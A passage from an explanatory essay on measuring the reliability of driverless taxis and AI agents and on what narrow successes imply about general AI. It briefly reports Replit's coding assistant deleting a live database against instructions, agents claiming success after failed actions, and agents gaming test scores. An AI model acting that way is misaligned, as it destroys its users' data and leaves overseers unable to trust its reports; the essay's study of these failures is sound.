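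6. Decide in advance which events will stop the service, and include events without a collision, such as entering a closed lane. If one recurs after a remedy, keep the cars out of that situation until they have passed a new test with a supervisor on board, counting every takeover that prevented a failure as a failure.

Step 5 can miss a changed decision if there are too few recordings or the new software would have led the car somewhere else, so even an update that changes no decisions on the recordings should go to a small part of the fleet first. If 100 of the thousand taxis get the update and each meets two stopped school buses a day, they will collect 3,000 encounters in 15 school days.

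The first step, listing the situations, is the hardest because the list will omit any that nobody has thought of. To allow for these, a company can apply the Good-Turing estimate to the near misses that supervised cars log on the motorway, which estimates the chance that the next near miss will be of a new kind. If that chance is still high, the company should keep the supervisors in the cars, even if it has enough evidence for every situation on its list.

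## Measuring the reliability of general-purpose AI agents

An AI *agent* is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The situations an agent will meet are much harder to list in advance than those a driverless taxi will meet on new roads, because the same agent may process a refund and then debug a program. Researchers therefore give agents a fixed set of tasks and count how many they complete. The unit of exposure is one attempt at one task, and a failure is usually any attempt that ends with the wrong result, even if the mistake could not have hurt anyone.

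### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most tests report average success, the share of all attempts that succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on simulated customer-service requests, introduced a stricter measure called pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible sets of *k* of those attempts that contain only successes. For example, if four of five attempts succeed, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate for two attempts is 6/10. An older measure, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

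Two agents can both average 60% success on 100 tasks if one always completes the same 60 and the other has a 60% chance of completing each task on any attempt. Over eight attempts at each task, the first agent succeeds every time on 60% of the tasks and never on the rest. The second is expected to succeed every time on fewer than 2% of the tasks, but at least once on more than 99.9%.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Software then checked the simulated company records, so an agent failed if it refunded the wrong order, even if it wrote a polite reply.

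| Agent | Average success | Tasks completed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, but Astra has more than twice as many tasks that it completes on every attempt. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row. It did better than that, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. This helps users who can find out which tasks the agent handles well. But 20 successes in a row on one task show only that the success rate is at least about 86%, at 95% confidence.

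The right measure depends on how people will use the agent. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents on business software, reports success on all five runs and omits success after retries because retrying doesn't match the intended use. Repeated runs can also reveal consistent failure. In one category of 18 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents had no task that they got right on all three attempts, and the best agent had two.

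### Has reliability risen as fast as capability?

Users rarely repeat a request word for word, so an agent also has to cope with different wording. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this and several other kinds of reliability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times, then attempted five rewordings of it. The researchers also made tools fail 20% of the time, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

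The score for rewording is the success rate on reworded tasks divided by the rate on the originals, capped at 1, so an agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many still did worse when tasks were reworded. Recent models' stated confidence was more accurate, and they broke fewer rules. Consistency between runs stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

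This finding depends on a definition of reliability that deliberately leaves out accuracy. If an agent completes a task in a share *p* of its runs, its consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, and an agent that improves from never completing the task to completing it 90% of the time drops from 1 to 0.64. Reliability in the sense of a low failure rate has therefore improved more than the overall score suggests. The study still gives good reason to doubt that a more accurate model will behave more predictably. It used only one agent setup per test, and its overall score leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

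### A half-life for agents

Average success also depends on how hard the tasks are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposes a measure that accounts for this. Skilled people do each task first, and the time they take is the task's length. METR then fits a curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, and the agent itself may take more or less time.

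Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time, however far it has got. This is a *constant hazard*. Success then halves with every additional *T*₅₀, the 50% horizon, so the chance of completing a task of length *t* is (1/2)^(*t*/*T*₅₀). The horizon at success rate *p* is

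*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln *p* / ln 0.5.

This makes the 80% horizon 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon 0.014 times. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. The model would hold if a task were a long chain of steps and any error ruined it, as in the chain calculation used earlier to set targets. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

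Ord found that the constant-hazard model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. But Claude Opus 4.5 had horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes for Opus 4.5.

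METR's newer suite of tasks gives less extreme results for the same model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of almost 2.5 and the 80% horizon by only 1.4. This is weak evidence that reliability is falling behind, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 80% horizon runs from 27 to 170 minutes. Over the longer period in METR's original paper, the two horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days respectively.

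### Hard tasks and easy tasks of the same length

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon can be low even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half of the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of 40 hours. The overall 50% horizon is then about 2 hours 20 minutes and the 80% horizon about 22 minutes, a ratio of 0.16. The ratio is low because the difficult tasks cause nearly all the failures at short lengths, and the easy ones keep the average success rate near 50% at much longer lengths.

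Ord raised this possibility in a footnote, and the data suggest that tasks do vary widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of succeeding on every task, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result in all six of METR's usual runs.

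In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) reports that Ord has since abandoned the idea that an agent's hazard is constant and concluded that it falls as a task goes on. Zhao argues that the curve can't support that conclusion either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard rises within every task.

Repeated runs provide a better test. If each task has a constant hazard, an agent's chance of completing a one-hour task twice should equal its chance of completing a two-hour task once, averaged over tasks. Zhao found that, for five leading models on METR's original suite, both runs succeeded more often than this predicts. This counts against a constant or falling hazard, but only if tasks of different lengths are otherwise similar and runs don't share accidental problems. The result on the newer suite depends on how METR obtained the human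 times. Zhao also accepts that human time may simply be a loose measure of how difficult a task is for an agent.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks that took people 2 minutes and tasks that took 30. An agent's success rate is therefore nearly flat over that range, so a small change in its results can move the task length at which it crosses 80% by many minutes. This may partly explain why Opus 4.5's 80% horizon rose from 27 to 49 minutes between suites while its 50% horizon barely changed.

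The choice of curve matters even more at higher success rates. With Opus 4.5's original 50% horizon, the constant-hazard model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the published 50% and 80% points, gives about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

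### Tasks longer than the test

Long horizons are also hard to measure. The newer suite contains 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). If an agent completes most of them, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had already found that results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent 50% horizon estimates by up to 20%.

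On 20 November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

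The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more robust than any single horizon.

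A horizon also applies only to the kind of work tested. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A difference is unsurprising because real work is messier than a test that software can score. However, five months is a short period for judging a trend.

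### What 200 successes can show

If an agent completes all 200 tasks in a test, the zero-failure formula shows only that its success rate is at least about 98.5%, or 1.8 nines, at 95% confidence. Showing 99.9% takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure, and 99.99% takes about 30,000.

Repeating the same tasks doesn't make up for having too few different ones. If an agent completed all 507 of Li and colleagues' tasks on all 20 attempts, the result would support a reliability of only 99.4% on new tasks of the same kind. Treating the 10,140 successes as if each came from a different task would overstate this as 99.97%. Similar tasks also add less evidence than unrelated ones. METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, and if tasks in a family always succeeded or failed together, a perfect score would support only 96.3%.

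Errors in the answer key also limit the reliability a test can measure. If 1% of the answers in the key are wrong, an agent that does everything correctly appears to fail 1% of the time, so the test can't distinguish 99% reliability from 99.99%. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Even a perfect score on those 26 would support only the claim that the agent succeeds at least about 89% of the time.

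Testers can examine each failure by hand, which takes little work once failures are rare. This finds correct results that the test marked wrong, but it misses failures that the test marked as successes. An agent may also find a way to get a high score without doing the task. METR uses software to look for such runs, then has several people review the suspicious ones. To support a claim of 99.99% reliability, a tester would have to be confident that far fewer than one in 10,000 recorded successes are actually failures. The methods described earlier for estimating rare outputs need less testing, but they still depend on a correct way to recognise a failure.

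### Checking, retrying and human review

The failure rate that matters to a user is the share of wrong results that get through to the end, and a good check can make this much lower than the agent's own failure rate. Suppose an agent gets 90% of attempts right, and a check accepts every right answer but also lets through one wrong answer in ten. The benefit of retrying depends on whether the agent fails at random or always on the same tasks:

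| Procedure | Wrong results if failures are random | Wrong results if the same tasks always fail |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 10% | 10% |
| One attempt, then a person takes over rejected tasks | 1% | 1% |
| Up to ten attempts, then a person takes over | 1.1% | 6.5% |

If failures are random, retrying spares people from doing almost all the rejected tasks and adds hardly any errors. If the same tasks always fail, a wrong answer gets past the check within ten attempts 65% of the time. GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks lie between these cases. Even with a perfect check, retrying could raise its success rate only from about half to about two-thirds, because it failed every attempt at the remaining third of tasks.

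The check also has to examine the actual result. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid changes to the records, and that agents sometimes carried on as if a failed action had worked, so an agent's own report that it has finished is a poor check. A second language model may be a better check, but it can make the same mistakes as the first. Retrying can also cause harm. Li and colleagues reset the records before each attempt, but a company can't take back an email or a payment so easily, and a second attempt may send it again.

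Human review works well for coding assistants. Rabanser and colleagues say these assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because people approve the output before using it. But review becomes less efficient as agents improve. If an agent makes one error per 1,000 results and each review takes five minutes, a reviewer spends about 83 hours for every error, and is likely to lose concentration, as supervisors of automated machines do. Sending people only the results in which the agent has low confidence would save time, but it would catch errors reliably only if the agent's confidence were a good guide to which results are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that confidence had generally become a better guide on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

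A person also has to review any irreversible action before the agent takes it. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A person who checked the finished work would have found that error too late. The company could have required approval for every deletion or denied the assistant permission to delete live data.

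## What success in a narrow task says about general capability

People use driverless cars as evidence about AI in general, and they draw opposite conclusions. On one view, cars took decades to become dependable, so general AI will too. On another, cars now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so machines will soon match people at most other work. A related argument starts from broad tests and concludes that a model with high scores is safe to use in a dangerous job. (*General AI* here means a system that can do most of the mental work people do.)

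### From slow driving to slow general AI

The argument for slow progress has three premises:

1. In driving, good demonstrations came many years before dependable service.
2. Rare failures caused the delay.
3. Other valuable work also requires very low failure rates.

If all three are true, impressive demonstrations of general AI should come many years before AI that can do the work unsupervised.

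Karpathy gave a version of this argument in October 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a truck at Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself in 1986, and that one of Waymo's early cars gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. Yet he considered self-driving nowhere near finished, because the cars were few, uneconomical and dependent on remote staff. He expected a similar gap between demonstration and product wherever failure has serious consequences, including in software that holds personal data, but not in casual programming.

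*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, puts more weight on adoption. They treat invention, product development and adoption as separate processes that move at different speeds. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, with safety-critical work among the slowest to change.

The dates support the claim that demonstrations came years before deployment. In *Self-driving car bets*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2023) considers Phoenix in 2022 the first deployment that might have met his standard for a public service. Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area on 24 February 2026, according to the Associated Press (2026). Service therefore reached one city about eight years after Karpathy's ride and ten cities about 12 years after it, or 40 years after the 1986 truck. Anyone who applies this delay to general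 AI has to choose which demonstration to count from, and a range of 12 to 40 years doesn't rule out much.

Karpathy's complaint about scale is already somewhat dated. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, a record for the state. His complaint about cost may still hold, since Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

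Rare failures clearly caused some of the delay. Cruise's programme ended after one severe crash. Waymo had extended freeway rides to five metropolitan areas, then stopped all freeway rides because of closed lanes, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).

But other things slowed the cars too. Christiano mentions the pandemic, which set back ride-hailing. The computer also has to fit in the car and run on its battery. A commenter on his post estimated that Tesla's driving chip draws 36 watts, or about 0.7% of the battery over ten hours of driving. If power use grew in proportion, a computer ten times as powerful would use about 7%, and one a hundred times as powerful about 65%. The largest language models run in data centres, so their developers don't face this limit, and much of their progress came from making the models bigger.

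Comparing error rates can also exaggerate how far machine learning falls short of human drivers. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile and drivers kill one person per 100 million miles, one decision in ten billion is fatal, which is a reliability of ten nines (99.99999999%). In 2022, the best models correctly read about 99.9% of the digits in MNIST, a standard handwriting test, which is three nines. These figures have different units, and the gap of seven nines would grow to eight if we counted 1,000 decisions a mile. The driving figure also counts only fatal decisions, although most bad decisions on the road kill nobody, whereas the MNIST figure counts every misread digit.

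### Which jobs need a driver's reliability?

Christiano doubts that other work is much like driving. Even for people, he says, driving is unusual because most of it is easy and the main challenge is avoiding mistakes in rare dangerous moments. Software engineers, by contrast, can think before they act and test their code. Karpathy would reply that a mistake in some programs can expose the social security numbers of hundreds of millions of people.

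Both are right about some jobs, and a rough formula helps to tell which. Let *v* be the money a machine saves on each task, *L* the loss from a failure that does its full damage, and *c* the share of failures that somebody catches or reverses in time. Leaving out the cost of checking, the machine is worth using if its failure rate *p* is low enough that

*p* < *v* / ((1 − *c*) · *L*).

The amounts in this table are invented:

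| Task | Saving per task | Loss from a failure | Share caught or reversed | Highest worthwhile failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an advertisement | $20 | $100 | none | 1 in 5 |
| Changing a live database, with good backups | $50 | $1 million | 99% | 1 in 200 |
| Changing a live database, without backups | $50 | $1 million | none | 1 in 20,000 |
| Driving a taxi passenger five miles | $10 | $10 million | none | 1 in 1 million |

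The highest and lowest of these rates differ by a factor of 200,000. Slow progress in driving is therefore a reason to expect slow progress in unsupervised surgery, but hardly any reason to expect it in advertising. (The formula counts only money. A taxi service that killed someone once per million of these trips would be about 20 times as deadly as human drivers.)

Driving software was also specialised. Years of work on recognising cyclists did not help automate accounting or translation, whereas improving a general model helps with many jobs at once. General models also improved quickly, with the 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks growing about twelvefold in roughly a year. Someone who expects slow progress can reply that a 50% success rate is useless in a dangerous job, and that each job has its own rare failures, which a better general model may not remove.

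The formula also helps with a second reply, about agents that exceed their authority. An agent can do damage beyond its assigned task, as Replit's coding assistant did. If an agent that drafts advertisements can also reach the customer database, the possible loss is $1 million rather than $100, and the company can tolerate that kind of failure at most once in 50,000 tasks. This makes ordinary office work more like driving than it first appears. But the company has a remedy that driving lacks, since it can deny the agent access to the database.

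Christiano thinks driving could easily be as hard for a machine as science or engineering, or harder, because evolution made people excellent at perceiving and reacting to the world. Many people assume driving is easier and expect machines to master it first. If Christiano is right, machines could become good scientists before they become good drivers, and we could infer little about either science or programming from slow progress in driving.

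The argument is therefore a good reason to expect a long wait for AI that works alone where failures are expensive and irreversible, but a much weaker reason to expect one for AI that does difficult mental work while people check the results.

### From working cars to general competence

The optimistic argument also has three premises:

1. Driverless cars now work.
2. Driving takes a broad understanding of the physical world and of other people.
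3. A machine with that understanding has covered much of the distance to doing everything else.

The *first-step fallacy* is the assumption that AI research moves along a single continuum that ends in general AI, so that any improvement counts as progress towards that end. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, repeats a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who said this reasoning was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought that common sense was the obstacle people overlooked.

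Mitchell, a computer scientist, gives three examples of systems that people called first steps toward general AI: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Deep Blue's chess skill did not turn into skill at office work, but GPT-3's successors now complete software tasks that take people hours. Anyone who argues that a narrow success is a first step toward general capability needs to give a reason to expect further progress, but calling the argument a first-step fallacy doesn't show that progress will stop.

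Success in a narrow task is good evidence of general capability if the same system, or the same method with little extra work, can do other jobs. By this test, Waymo's success is weak evidence, because so much of it comes from preparation for one job. Waymo chooses where its cars drive and prepares detailed maps of the streets. Its Los Angeles service covered 210 square miles before an expansion in November 2026, and still didn't serve the city's main airport, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). The project began in 2009, and the company raised $5.6 billion for its 2025 expansion alone.

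People also help robotaxis operate. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) lists staff whom passengers can call, staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who go out to close a door that a passenger left open. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he adds that the gig workers earn around $20 a visit, and that people believe robotaxis need remote advice every few miles.

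One request for help every three miles seems too many for Waymo. If 3,000 cars averaged 20 miles an hour and requested help that often, they would make 20,000 requests an hour. Each of Waymo's 70 remote operators would have to answer one every 13 seconds, or every 25 seconds if only half the cars were driving. Either most requests take almost no time, or requests are rarer than Brooks suggests.

Brooks also describes an encounter that shows what the cars may lack. In November 2025, a delivery truck stood outside his house on a steep San Francisco street, with a nine-foot load sticking out beyond its side. An empty Waymo car came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked straight at it until it backed up, then had to do so twice more. He thinks the car could have injured the delivery driver. It eventually turned and went back up the hill, which Brooks attributes to a remote worker.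 He says a human driver would have understood the situation and turned around.

One encounter can't show how often the cars misunderstand a scene, and the crash record shows that, with all this help, they hurt people much less often than human drivers do. Waymo is also expanding where it operates. In January 2026, Brooks noted that the company had made no promises about cities with heavy snow, but by November its service had reached Denver. The cars do work, but their success depends on the combination of cars, maps, staff and chosen streets. Using the same driving software in a warehouse or a kitchen would require redoing most of this work.

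### Driving models that start from general ones

The case against the optimistic argument weakens if driving software is no longer specialized. Waymo already builds its simulator on a general model, Genie 3, so there general ability came first and driving benefited from it. But a simulator only provides practice, and the car still needs software that can drive.

Suppose a company adapts a general-purpose model to drive and finds that it needs only a thousandth as much driving data as a specialist model to reach the same crash rate. Most of its driving ability would come from what it had learned elsewhere, presumably including how loads overhang trucks and how people behave around them. That would be good evidence that the general model can also learn other physical jobs with little additional training data. If it needed nearly as much driving data as the specialist, its general training would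 have added little, and its success would be no better evidence about other jobs than the specialist's.

A comparison between a general model and a specialized driving system would have to include rare failures, because the general model could quickly learn to drive well on an average day and still do worse than the specialized system in the situations that cause deaths.

Driving gives one reason to doubt claims that general AI has already arrived. A machine that could do everything a person can do could drive wherever a person can, which is what SAE's Level 5 requires. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that nobody claimed to have reached that level. This doesn't show how long machines will take to gain any human abilities they still lack. A general model might also be able to drive but be too large or slow to run on a car's computer.

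### From test scores to a dangerous job

The third argument is that if a model scores as well as people do on a broad test of an ability that a particular job needs, it can do that job as reliably as people can.

Mitchell argues that tests such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a set of language tasks, covered only very limited versions of the skills in their names, and that some let a model find the right answer through patterns in the questions, without using the skill. By 2021 the best models scored higher on that evaluation than the people who served as the comparison, and journalists reported that computers had overtaken people at reading. Language models have improved enormously since then, but those tests still cover the same limited versions of the skills.

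An average score can hide dangerous errors even when the test measures exactly the right skill. Suppose two medical models each answer 950 of 1,000 questions correctly. One model's 50 mistakes are all about rare facts that never affect treatment, while the other's include five that would give a patient a fatal dose. If a hospital asks 100,000 similar questions a year, the second model would recommend a fatal dose about 500 times. The first model made no such errors in the test, but by the zero-failure formula, its record is still consistent with up to 300 a year.

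Passing a short exam is stronger evidence of general ability in a person than in a model. Hospitals can rely on a short licensing exam for doctors partly because it only has to measure what varies between people. It doesn't have to test whether a new doctor knows that patients feel pain or notices when a decimal point makes a dose absurd, because almost everyone who passes has those abilities, whereas a model can pass without them. Doctors also train under supervision before they work alone, so colleagues have a chance to see mistakes that the exam didn't reveal.

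Christiano, who once misjudged self-driving from outside the field, similarly found that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was much bigger than scores on academic tests suggested. A commenter on his post adds that solving the obvious problem often reveals many smaller ones that must also be solved before the service works. For example, a Waymo taxi can't leave if its last passenger didn't close the door, a problem that no test of driving skill would reveal.

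A low score is often more informative than a high one. A model that fails a written test on identifying dangerous drug combinations shouldn't prescribe drugs, but passing the test doesn't show that it can handle the rare cases that come up in actual prescribing.

### How the forecasts turned out

Forecasts about self-driving cars have a poor reputation, which both sides use in arguments about AI. This table compares some of them with what happened:

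| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020 (*Business Insider*) | 2016 | Waymo had about 4,000 in 2026 |
| Over a million self-driving Teslas within about a year (Elon Musk) | 2019 | Did not happen |
| Driverless ride services in ten US cities by July 2023, 60% likely (Christiano) | 2016 | Happened about two and a half years late |
| The same in ten of the 50 largest US cities, with a median date of about January 2026 (Christiano) | 2023 | Roughly right |
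| No driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up point in a major US city before 2032 (Brooks) | 2018 | Arguably wrong by about eight years |
| No driverless taxi service in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 (Brooks) | 2018 | Still open, with 15 cities in November 2026 |

The boldest forecasts did badly. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions by executives, mostly from about 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

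Christiano disputes the usual lesson that everyone was wildly optimistic. Almost everyone he talked to in 2016 thought even odds were too generous, and three people who worked on self-driving cars said the idea seemed crazy. This is compatible with Brooks's chart, because executives raising money and engineers talking in private are different groups. Someone who read only the headlines would have had a poor idea of what engineers expected.

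Christiano lost about a dozen similar bets, but they depended on nearly the same event, so they amount to little more than one miss. A 60% forecast implies a 40% chance that the event won't happen, and a 10% forecast implies a 90% chance, so the miss is evidence for the lower forecast by odds of only 0.9 to 0.4, or a little over two to one. With hindsight, Christiano thinks 30–40% would have been reasonable in 2016, and 10% would have been about as bad as 60%.

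His later forecast was much better. In a comment on the 2023 post, he guessed that the public would be able to hail a driverless car in ten of the 50 largest cities in about two and a half years. Waymo got there within weeks of that date, if one counts metropolitan areas and includes the four newest, where Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) explains that riders initially needed an invitation. A working service already existed in Phoenix when he made the forecast, so he was predicting how fast a company would expand, which is probably easier than predicting when the technology would work.

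Brooks's forecasting record is good, but his definitions make it look better. He concedes that by the start of 2025 Waymo had a San Francisco service that looked and felt like the one he had ruled out until 2032. He doesn't count it as a clear miss, because remote staff assist the cars and passengers can't always choose where to get in or out. But in mid-2026 he decided that services with remote staff would count towards his 50-city forecast. Under that looser definition, his 2032 forecast was far too pessimistic. Many of his forecasts also say only that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they would still count as correct if it happened much later or never.

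Brooks considers the 50-city forecast settled because he can't see Waymo growing from ten cities to 50 in 2027. That may be too confident. Waymo had five cities at the end of 2025 and 15 about ten months later. If it keeps adding one a month, it will have about 29 at the end of 2027, and Brooks will be right. But if the number keeps growing by the same percentage each month, it will reach about 70, and he will be wrong. The freeway ban makes the slower path more likely.

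None of this shows precisely how much to correct forecasts about general AI. Christiano reports that his experience with self-driving made him trust sceptics a little more. In 2023, he gave about a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He had spent 10 to 20 hours studying self-driving before his bets and thousands of hours thinking about AI. He also noted that people working on self-driving had thought his 2016 odds were too high, while the AI researchers he respected most thought 30% was too low.

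### When one job is informative about another

An analogy between two jobs is only as good as their resemblance in the features that determine how much reliability they need and how quickly engineers can achieve it. Five features matter most:

| Feature | Driving a taxi in an approved city | Writing code that people review | Running a company's live computer systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Can kill someone | Usually some wasted time | Can destroy data or stop a service |
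| Speed of feedback | Serious crashes take millions of miles to appear | Tests take minutes | Some damage stays hidden for months |
| Ability to check | Almost none before the car acts | A person can check before anyone uses the code | Good only if the agent waits for approval |
| Variety of situations | Large, but the company chooses the streets | Large, but people choose the tasks | Large, and attackers keep adding to it |
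| Safe stop | Usually available | Always available, by not using the code | Missing in the middle of some operations |

Writing code that a human reviews has little in common with driving, so the slow progress of self-driving cars is poor evidence about it. An agent in charge of live systems is much more like a self-driving taxi. Its job is harder in some respects, because a car company can start with the easiest streets, while an agent connected to the internet can face an attacker on its first day.

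Speed of feedback probably deserves more attention than it gets, because developers can reach the same failure rate sooner in one job than in another. The fleet of a thousand taxis needs more than two and a half years to drive 100 million miles. If software can score the results correctly, a developer can run a coding agent on thousands of different tasks overnight, find the failures and try again the next day. The developer of an agent that gives medical advice may have to wait years to learn whether the advice was right, so the agent could improve more slowly than self-driving cars did, even if its mistakes were less deadly.

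The five features indicate how hard it is to make a system dependable, but not whether it has the ability a job requires. A strong record in one job is good evidence of that ability in another only if the same model does both, the situations overlap, and people give it similar help.

Companies can also change some of the features that determine how reliable a system must be. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and the bank can't reverse a payment. That job resembles driving, because errors can be serious and there is no time to catch them. If the company holds every payment for a day and has someone approve the large ones, the job becomes more like writing code for review, and a much less reliable agent may be good enough. A taxi can't add a delay like this when it is approaching a pedestrian.
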